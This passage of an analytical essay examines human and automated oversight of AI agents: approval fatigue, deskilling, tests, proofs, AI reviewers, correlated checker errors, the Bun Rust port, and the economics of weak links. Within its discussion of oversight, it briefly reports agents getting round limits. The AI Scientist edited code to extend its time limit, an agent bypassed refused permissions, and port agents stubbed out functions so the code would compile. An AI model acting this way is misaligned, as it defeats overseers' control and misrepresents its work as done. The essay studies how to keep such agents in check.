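Being careful in general does not seem to prevent routine approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Nearly three quarters of respondents knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, but they reported no more care than the rest, even after adjusting for how much each person used agents. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of permission requests, only 3 of the 16 participants said beforehand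 that they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

Human review fails partly because approval requests are poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

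Habitual approval can also lead to worse decisions later. Some proposed tools would use a user's past approvals to decide which actions to allow in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. A tool that learned from such approvals would keep allowing actions that the user had approved only because she was tired or rushed.

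Each request interrupts a developer's own work, which gives developers a reason to dismiss it. Refund clerks don't have that reason, but they face hundreds of similar decisions a day, often with a target to meet, so they may also get into the habit of dismissing requests.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also warned that automation erodes the skills it depends on. Operators of her time could take over in an emergency because they had once run the process by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators would have the least practice.

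Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a decline in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Experienced doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during an examination, but still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

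If the AI caused this drop, even experienced specialists can lose part of a skill within months. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover the skill if they practised without AI.

Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. In Anthropic's trial *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a reviewer has to do. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but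 that difference could be due to chance. The result is more credible because Anthropic has little commercial reason to publish it, though the trial covered only a single session.

Catalini and colleagues fear that automating junior work will leave firms without competent checkers. This depends on effects like these lasting for years, and there is some evidence against it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who asked the AI for explanations or used it to understand concepts scored about as well as those without AI. The low scores came from people who let it do most of the work. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners, but the result suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning.

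Evidence from work similar to the refund shop's supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it still resolved problems faster than they had before it was introduced, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. However, while using the assistant they still talked to customers and chose what to write, which is more practice than a clerk gets by pressing an approval button.

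Firms may also be able to teach checking as a separate skill. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which radiologists' experience did not reliably predict how much they gained from AI, but those with a more accurate idea of how often they were right gained more. If this holds elsewhere, firms could improve their checkers by showing them their own record of right and wrong calls, without making them spend years on routine cases.

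The colonoscopy study and the coding trial suggest that people who stop doing the work are at serious risk of losing skill, but none of these studies followed trainees for years. In the meantime, a shop can reduce the risk by having each clerk decide 20 requests a day before seeing the system's answer, which would take her 40 minutes. This would keep her in practice and let the shop learn how often she and the system disagree.

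### What useful oversight requires

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue that overseeing an agent requires four things: knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and the ability to intervene in time. They argue that products focus on intervention because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. However, a pause button helps little if the overseer can't tell when to press it.

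A refund shop could test each condition separately.

| Condition | What the clerk needs | How the shop can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An idea of which requests the system gets wrong | Ask her to predict its errors, then compare with an audit |
| Observation | The order, the photograph and the rule behind each decision | Add cases in which one of these doesn't match |
| Control | The power to lower the refund cap or exclude a product | Check that the new limit holds when the system meets it |
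| Timely intervention | A way to stop payments before the money leaves | Run a drill and time it from the first bad refund |

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had full control, since they made every diagnosis. Their main problem was that they misjudged how much the AI's opinion added to their own, and training would help with that. Someone who approves a script without being able to see what it will do needs a screen that shows its effects.

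Builders often have an agent explain its own steps so that people can observe its work. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. An explanation may help someone with a task and still be poor evidence of how the agent reached its answer, so an auditor should rely on records of what the agent did.

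Control can fail because agents look for ways around obstacles. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a system whose experiments exceeded the time limit set by its developers. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent found another way to continue, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was keeping to the limit they had set. A refund cap, for example, should therefore be built into the payment system, where the agent can't change it.

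Passi and Singh also want organisations to give overseers time and training, and to name who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it redo the work. Without these, the overseer is mainly there to take the blame. These measures cost money that the usual case for automation leaves out. If a proper check takes two minutes and the shop's targets allow 30 seconds, the shop has in effect chosen to let overseers catch fewer errors.

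They go too far in claiming that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail. Some failures are too minor to justify the attention needed to prevent them, and a checker can add errors of her own. Their conditions are more useful for deciding whether an approval step is worth having. A shop that can't meet them would do better to drop routine approvals and have its clerks check large refunds and a random sample of the rest.

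## Replacing human review with tests, proofs and other AI systems

A refund shop that can't afford to have clerks check its system's work properly can try to automate the checking so that most cases no longer need a clerk. Software can test an output by running it, a small trusted program can check a formal proof about it, or a second AI can review it. These checks usually cost much less per case than a person's time. But somebody still has to specify what counts as a right answer, and if that definition is wrong, the checker will pass any work that matches it.

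### Tests that run the output

A test runs a program on an input and compares the result with an answer somebody wrote in advance. For the refund system, a test could pair an old request about a broken lamp with the decision an experienced clerk made. Once the shop has a few thousand such cases, it can rerun them whenever it changes the model and pay only for the computing.

A system can pass every test and still make many errors. If it handles 3,000 randomly chosen past requests without a mistake, the shop can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong. At a hundred thousand refunds a day, that could still mean up to a hundred bad decisions. Rare mistakes are also hard to find by testing, since one that affects 1 request in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of turning up among 1,000 test cases.

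The estimate is also reliable only if future requests resemble past ones, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to change theirs. If the clerk misread the refund rules when she decided the old cases, the system will score higher on the test by repeating her mistake.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a closely watched attempt to rely on tests in this way. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner, its creator, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, which kept causing memory leaks and crashes. He then had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors before the program runs.

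Sumner was the only engineer supervising the port, which took 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner has an interest in the port looking like a success, since Anthropic owns Bun, employs him, and gave him access to one of its models before release.

The change added about a million lines, too many for anyone to review in the usual way. Someone reading 400 lines an hour would need more than a year of full-time work. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million individual checks of its behaviour. They are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so he could run the same tests on the new version. He merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

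He also used AI reviewers. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner was a human on the loop for most of this. He spent three hours planning the translation with Claude, monitored the agents' output and read a lot of the new code beside the old. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that didn't compile, which removed the errors but left those functions doing nothing. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped within a few hours.

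#### Defects found later

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and then broke. The team has fixed them all. One came from a check that also did necessary work. Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so the work was done only in debug builds. Another lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Both got through because the tests didn't reproduce the conditions that exposed them.

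The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. Prisma, an outside company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tried the same script on both versions. The Zig version had used more than 900 MiB of memory by about the 96th round, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. In July the programmer Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code was already running on the Rust version.

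*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release on 20 August. Two weeks later, the notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for 202 issues, at least eight of them labelled as regressions in 1.4.0. One of these regressions made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less fail too early. The notes don't attribute the regressions to the port, which would be hard to do because 1.4.0 also added many features and fixed over 2,900 issues.

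Shortly before the release, a Bun user named Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that it was weeks late and that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. This is decent evidence that the agents were producing changes faster than the team could handle them. It is weak evidence about how many defects the port introduced, which Piirainen doesn't measure.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says other teams could probably repeat the port if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and tests so thorough that passing them means the software works. Tests that thorough are hard to write, but a port makes them easier because the old program already defines the right behaviour. An insurer could replace an old claims system the same way, by running the old and new systems on the same claims and investigating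 every difference. A shop writing a new refund policy couldn't use this method because it has nothing to compare the policy against.

### Formal proofs

A test covers only the cases somebody chose, while a formal proof can cover every possible case. The proof's author writes the claim and each step of the argument in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote it. People still have to trust the kernel and the starting assumptions, and understand the statement that was proved.

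The Rust compiler does something similar for a limited set of claims, such as guaranteeing that ordinary Rust code won't free the same memory twice. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't verify, and about 4% of Bun's new code was in such blocks in July. Piirainen takes the number of blocks as a sign that the port didn't deliver the promised safety. That seems too harsh, since most of them are single lines, such as calls to libraries in other languages, and the marks, which the Zig code lacked, show a reviewer where to look. A checker can also have faults, however. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers using AI found a new bug in the Rust compiler.

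A proof can't establish that the proven statement matches what its author wanted. Suppose the shop proves that its system never refunds more than the customer paid. A system that refuses every refund would also satisfy this theorem. The shop could add that the system must pay every valid claim, but it would then have to define a valid claim, and no proof can establish that the lamp in a photograph is really broken. Formal proofs are therefore much better suited to calculations and software than to judgements about the outside world.

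Mathematics should be the ideal case for replacing human review, but even there the checking is incomplete. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, only some of them machine-checked. If a mathematician needs a week to referee each one, she would take about 14 years to finish. The manuscripts without a machine-checked proof still need that full week. For the rest, she can skip the argument and read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which might take an afternoon. She has to read these carefully, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. She also has to decide whether the result is new or interesting, which the proof checker can't do.

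### Teams that ship code nobody reads

A few teams have dropped human code review as a matter of policy. The security company StrongDM described a "software factory" in 2026 in which people may neither write nor review the code. It keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase so that the agents can't tailor their work to them, and an AI judges whether the results would satisfy a user. *Harness engineering* describes a similar approach at OpenAI, where a team merged its agents' code with few blocking checks. Both teams wrote their own accounts, and neither compared its defects with those of a similar team that reads its code. The accounts therefore show that a team can ship a product this way, but not how good the product is.

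These teams are probably unusual. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked at agent-written pull requests that public projects had merged. The share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the usual share for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. Many projects seem to have merged agents' work unread at first and then gone back to reviewing it.

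The opposite happened at the company that doubled its output, where human review declined as automated review spread. The company had a target to meet and its own automated reviewers, while the people who maintain public projects often have to handle code from strangers. Like Gao and colleagues' figures, the comparison with human-written code depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

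### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer can assess qualities that no test or proof covers, such as whether a reply to a customer is polite or whether a report supports its conclusion. How many problems it catches depends heavily on whether it knows what the work was supposed to do.

Anthropic measured this with 21 known bugs in open-source software, according to Help Net Security. In each case, the program broke a rule it should have followed. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the code three times for each bug, and a bug counted as found if any attempt produced an input that triggered it.

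| Method | Found with the code alone | Found with the code and the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Most of the misses therefore happened because the model hadn't been given the rule, not because it couldn't find the fault. A shop that uses an AI reviewer for refunds should give it the full refund policy along with each decision. But the shop shouldn't expect a catch rate of 95%, because the researchers told the model which rule the code had broken, and a shop would have to do most of the review itself to learn that.

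Newer models did better with the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of this, since even without seeing the code, the most recent models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs that were public by the end of 2024. But newer models also did better on the nine bugs that no model recognised, of which Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The reviewers also found 316 bugs that weren't part of the test, which were verified by an AI judge rather than a person. Of these, 127 appear to have been new to the software's maintainers.

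#### Automated reviewers on GitHub

A reviewer that finds faults doesn't help if people ignore it. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) studied agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Projects merged 68.4% of the pull requests that only people had commented on and abandoned 21.6%. When only automated reviewers had commented, projects merged 45.2% and abandoned 34.9%.

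Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that automated reviewers should support people rather than replace them. These figures are weak evidence for that advice, though it may be good. Maintainers may have ignored pull requests they never wanted, so that only automated reviewers commented on them. The merge rate is also a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer that stopped bad code would lower it.

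They blame the abandoned work partly on irrelevant comments. In 59 of the 98 abandoned pull requests that had only automated comments, at most 30% of the comments concerned an important problem. They didn't calculate this share for the merged ones, so it's unclear whether irrelevant comments affected the outcome. The most common reviewer was GitHub's security scanner, so these results are weak evidence about language models that review code in general.

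More worryingly, an earlier analysis that they cite found that developers acted on 60% of human comments but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of automated ones, depending on the tool. If a reviewer finds 80% of errors but people act on only one comment in five because they can't tell which are useful, they correct only 16% of the errors. A tool that made fewer but better comments could easily lead them to correct more.

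### When checkers miss the same errors

A firm might hope to make up for an unreliable AI reviewer by adding another. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In practice, a subtle error is likely to get past both, so their misses are correlated. When each checker misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

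m² + r × m × (1 − m).

If two AI checkers each miss 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they will both miss the same error in 12% of cases (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), three times as often as independent checkers would.

Adding more checkers may then hardly help. For example, the correlation would be 0.5 if every copy of a model missed the same one-ninth of all errors and each copy independently missed a tenth of the rest.

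| Number of checkers | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, with this shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

Each copy the firm pays for after the second catches almost no additional errors. The firm would do better with a less accurate checker that fails on different cases. If that checker missed 40% of errors, independently of the first, the pair would miss only 8%.

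In the refund shop example, 4% of refunds are wrong and each puts $80 at stake. A second checker saves about 51 cents per refund if its misses are independent of the first checker's, and 26 cents if the correlation is 0.5. An AI review that costs a few cents is worth buying either way. The greater danger is that the shop raises its refund cap because it believes the two checkers together miss 4% of wrong refunds, when they miss 12%.

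Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This supports the warning from Catalini and colleagues that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. Such checks can still help, since even the pair that misses 12% does better than one checker alone.

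The Bun port may contain an example of errors that an AI writer and its AI reviewers both missed. Sumner separated the writer from the reviewers because the copy that writes code tends to favour getting it accepted. Separation helps with that bias, but the writer and reviewers were still the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. He reports that most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A reviewer comparing the two versions would naturally pass such code if it didn't know about the difference. A human reviewer might well have missed it too.

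Bun's tests were a more independent check because they ran the program instead of reading it and because the team had built them up around the old version. A firm can look for the same kind of difference between its own checkers. To measure how independent two checkers are, it could plant 200 known errors in ordinary work and count how many get past both. If each checker misses 40, about eight errors should get past both when their misses are independent, and about 24 when the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

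### One model in place of many people

Correlated errors matter just as much among the systems that do the work. Unlike 400 human clerks, who misunderstand things in different ways, 400 copies of one model with the same instructions will usually misunderstand the same thing.

Suppose the shop introduces a new rule that affects 2,000 of its 100,000 daily refunds. Each clerk has a 1% chance of misreading it, so about four clerks will, and together they will get about 20 refunds a day wrong. If a single model with the same 1% chance replaces the clerks, the expected number of errors is still 20 a day, but there is a 99% chance that it makes no errors and a 1% chance that it gets all 2,000 refunds wrong every day.

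The clerks' mistakes are also easier to notice, because sooner or later a colleague will decide a similar case differently and somebody will ask which of them is right. The model decides similar cases the same way, so its mistakes don't stand out. A fraudster who finds a story that the model accepts can also keep using it, whereas another clerk might refuse it.

On the other hand, a shared mistake is easy to correct once somebody has found it. When the agents on the Bun port started leaving functions empty, Sumner edited one set of instructions instead of retraining 64 people. The shop could fix its model in the same way and search its records for every refund the mistake affected. The damage therefore depends mostly on how long the mistake goes unnoticed. If each error costs $80, a misread rule costs the shop $160,000 when it notices after a day and $14.4 million after 90 days.

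The shop could bring back some variety, and shorten the delay, by also sending a random 1% of requests to a different model and having a clerk look at the cases where the two disagree. If the first model had misread the new rule, the clerk would see about 20 disagreements over it on the first day. This check would miss the error if the second model had misread the rule in the same way, which is another reason to have clerks decide some requests before they see the system's answer.

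## Why gains on single tasks shrink before the finished product

Suppose a clerk in the refund shop used to spend eight minutes preparing each refund and two minutes approving it. If AI takes over the preparation, she can finish five times as many refunds a day. Making the AI faster after that doesn't raise that number, because every refund still needs two minutes of her time. Her approval has become the weak link, the step that limits the whole process's output however fast the other steps become.

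Weak links may help explain why people often report large gains from AI while their employers see little, as in McKinsey's 2026 survey. The cost of AI and slow adoption could also explain that gap, so getting better evidence requires following work through each step.

### When one bad step spoils the product

In 1986 a faulty rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it in 1993. In his model, a firm multiplies the qualities of all the steps to get the value of the product:

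output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the quality of one step, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

Suppose AI does four steps of a five-step job at a quality of 0.99 each, and a person does the fifth at 0.5. If output is the product of the five qualities, it is 0.48. Perfecting all four AI steps would raise it only to 0.5, while improving the human step to 0.9 would raise it to 0.86.

Good human work also becomes more valuable as the AI improves. If each of the four AI steps has a quality of 0.8, raising the quality of the human step by 0.1 adds 0.04 to output. If each has a quality of 0.99, the same improvement adds almost 0.10. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes Autor's 2015 argument that automating some steps "increases the value of the remaining human links".

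*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies the same multiplication to colleagues, so a firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs. If AI makes one of two workers 20% more productive, the firm produces 20% more, but if it makes both 20% more productive, the firm produces 44% more. A trial that gives AI to only a few people can therefore underestimate its effect on a whole team.

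Kremer's model fits some steps much better than others. It fits well when a mistake makes all the earlier work worthless, as when a payment goes to the wrong account. It fits less well when a mistake does little harm, like a clumsy sentence in a refund letter.

### What people do with the time they save

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds people's time to Kremer's model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks, and when a machine takes over one of them, she can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this "focus". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

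*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the model step by step. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and each hour she spends on a task adds a to its quality, with no upper limit. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ and she divides her time equally among the rest, then

output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. If two hours give a task a quality of 1, output is 1. If a machine does one task as well as she did, she can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, and output rises to 2.37. If machines do two of the tasks that well, output rises to 4. A single machine that did its task half as well as she did would still raise output to 1.19.

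This is why automation can come in bundles. If a unit of output is worth $100 a day and each machine costs $145 a day, the firm has $100 a day with no machines, $92 after paying for one, and $110 after paying for two. It should therefore buy both machines or neither, but a firm that tried one at a time would reject both.

The example assumes that twice as much time makes a task twice as good. If quality grew with the square root of time, output would be 1.54 with one machine and 2 with two. The second machine would add less than the first, and the firm would have no reason to buy them together. A clerk who spends ten minutes on a simple refund instead of two probably won't decide it much better, while a lawyer may well find a better strategy with an extra afternoon. Firms should test whether more time improves the remaining work before they count on that gain.

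Focus can raise wages because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. The number of jobs depends on whether customers buy more when the product becomes cheaper or better. The shop would probably need fewer clerks, because cheaper refunds don't make lamps break more often. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* also points out that a firm gains most from automating the last human task, because it can save the whole wage only then. A worker could therefore become steadily more valuable as her other tasks are automated, until the last one is automated too and the firm no longer needs her.

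### How easily one input replaces another

The clerk's two-minute approval is an extreme case, because no amount of AI work can replace it. Often a firm can substitute AI work for some of the human's time. For example, if the AI attaches better evidence to each refund, the clerk can approve it faster.

The elasticity of substitution is a number for how easily one input replaces another. For AI work and human time, it is

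elasticity = % rise in AI work used per human hour / % fall in the price of AI work relative to human time.

If AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human time and a firm uses 2.5% more of it per human hour, the elasticity of substitution is 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, the firm has to use AI work and human time in fixed proportions. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

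Economists often use a production formula in which this elasticity, σ, is constant. If a firm multiplies the automated input by A and keeps human input the same, then

new output / old output = (s × Aʳ + 1 − s)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here s is the weight of the automated input. A weight of 0.5 means a 1% increase in that input initially raises output by about 0.5%.

With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, for example, r = −3 and s = 0.5. Doubling the automated input multiplies output by (0.5 / 8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21, an increase of 21%. With unlimited automated input, the first term disappears and output rises by only 26%. The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

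| Elasticity | Output gain if automated input doubles | If it rises tenfold | If it is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |

A doubling gives fairly similar results in every row, so a firm that has only doubled its AI work may not know how close it is to a limit.

### From lines of code to released software

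*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is one of the first empirical tests of the weak-link idea. It follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Developers write lines of code in files, save sets of changes as commits, and submit these to a project as pull requests. Occasionally they package the project as a release for users.

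The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Background agents take a task, work alone and return a pull request. Demirer and colleagues call background agents autonomous, although a person still decides whether to merge the pull request.

The matched event study paired each developer who started using a tool with one who had a similar record and had been active at the same time a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. Developers from the same year would have been a worse comparison, because many may have used AI without leaving a public trace. The next table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after developers started using each tool, relative to their own earlier output.

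| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

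In this study, interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. All the tools together raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports the second set of figures. The 741% should not be compared with the 30%, because the first figure is for one kind of tool and the second is for all of them.

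The combined figures add up effects on different developers, including some who started using autocomplete in 2022 and others who started using agents in 2025, so no single group increased its commits by 180%. If the gains multiply rather than add, commits rise by about 230% and releases by about 33%, and the gap is just as wide. The total for releases excludes background agents because they can't release software themselves.

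#### How reliable the estimates are

Developers may start using a new tool when they are about to get busy, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 109% increase in commits with interactive agents.

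The averages give every developer equal weight, regardless of activity. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. Weighting each quarter by how much it wrote before lowers the average increase to about 70%. The figures for releases cover only developers who had released something shortly before they started using the tool, and they may differ from other developers. But Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrink from stage to stage at every level of activity, so such differences are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

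Releases rose by 20% overall, but by 29% among users of Claude Code and hardly at all among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents. The difference could reflect the tools or the people who chose them.

#### An estimate of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues then applied the production formula to each stage, treating the output of one stage as an input to the next. They fitted it to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit had an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage.

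| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain the formula predicts from 228% more code | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Measured gain | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |

The fit is good, but a formula with two adjustable numbers should come fairly close to five results. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. They assume the same elasticity at every stage and hold human effort at the later stages fixed, although a developer who writes code faster can spend the time she saves on review.

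If the fitted numbers are right, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete would then have provided nearly all the benefit possible from writing code faster alone. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they probably helped with later steps too, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

### New apps that few people use

A release still has little value if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years but recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The fourth marketplace, SourceForge, showed no acceleration.

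Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals stayed flat or fell in all three stores with usage data (they had none for SourceForge).

They offer two explanations. The extra apps may be poor or unfinished, because developers still have to test them, polish them and find out what users want. Or the apps may be good, but people have limited attention and can't find them among all the others. The first explanation would be another weak link in production, while the second would be a limit on demand that better coding agents could not remove. They can't tell from their data which is right. An app store could find out by promoting a random selection of new apps and seeing whether people kept using them.

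Demirer and colleagues go further and argue that the extra apps didn't help people find ones that suited them better. They cite a rise in the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months, from about 79% to 86%. But if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have received at least ten ratings. Some users may well have found an app they preferred to their old one.

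The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and the data on agents cover just over a year. The pattern may also differ for other products. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 and that readers benefited from the wider choice.

### Whether the limit is temporary

People who expect large gains from AI can accept all this and still argue that weak links are temporary. *GATE* (2025), an economic model by Epoch AI, distinguishes between applying more AI to tasks it already does and automating a larger share of tasks. The ceiling in the production formula limits the gains from applying more AI to the same tasks, but automating new tasks raises that ceiling.

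| Weight of automated tasks | Most that output can grow at an elasticity of 0.5 | At an elasticity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.6 times |

The ceiling disappears only when AI can do everything. At an elasticity of 0.5, most of the growth comes from automating the last few tasks, so large gains could still follow a long period of modest ones. At 0.25, even automating 99% of the work leaves a tight limit. The dispute is partly about the elasticity, and the only estimate here comes from 2022 autocomplete tools.

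Agents are moving into later steps. Autocomplete only helped people write code, while background agents now open pull requests. At the company that doubled its output, automated reviewers checked most of them. Better models also seem to help. Among the first users of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025.

But the gap between coding and releasing has not yet narrowed. With autocomplete, releases rose by 10 percentage points and commits by 36, so the gain in releases was 28% of the gain in commits. With interactive agents, releases rose by 20 points and commits by 109, which lowered the ratio to 19%.

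Firms can also reorganise jobs. In Demirer and colleagues' chaining model, a firm adds AI to existing jobs in the short run, and in the long run it also changes what each job includes. Gains in that model come in jumps, so small gains today could precede a large one, but they are equally consistent with a lasting limit.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, is more cautious about how much reorganisation saves. In his model, gradual improvements in technology change what people do in their jobs, but adjusting the boundaries between jobs saves little unless the number of jobs changes or firms standardise how work passes between them. A refund shop might gain almost nothing by moving a few tasks from one clerk to another, but could gain a good deal by combining two jobs.

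In Eastwood's article, Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving resources to the late stages where work gets stuck. He also thinks AI can shorten some of those stages, such as approvals that are mostly red tape. Shortening an approval would help only if it wasn't catching any problems.

If the limit is loosening, each additional software commit should add more releases than it did in 2025, and people should use those releases. The time from finished code to release should also fall without an increase in defects, which the next section covers. Gans also wants records of how people divide their time before and after they adopt AI, measures of the quality of the work they still do, and job advertisements for new specialist roles. If newer agents kept raising the number of commits for another two or three years while releases and use stayed flat, it would be hard to call the weak links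 temporary.

A firm outside the software industry can collect the most useful numbers itself. An insurer with a backlog could count how many claims it assesses, approves and pays each week. If AI doubles the number of assessments but payments rise by only 10%, the insurer should look for the delay between assessment and payment before it buys a faster model.

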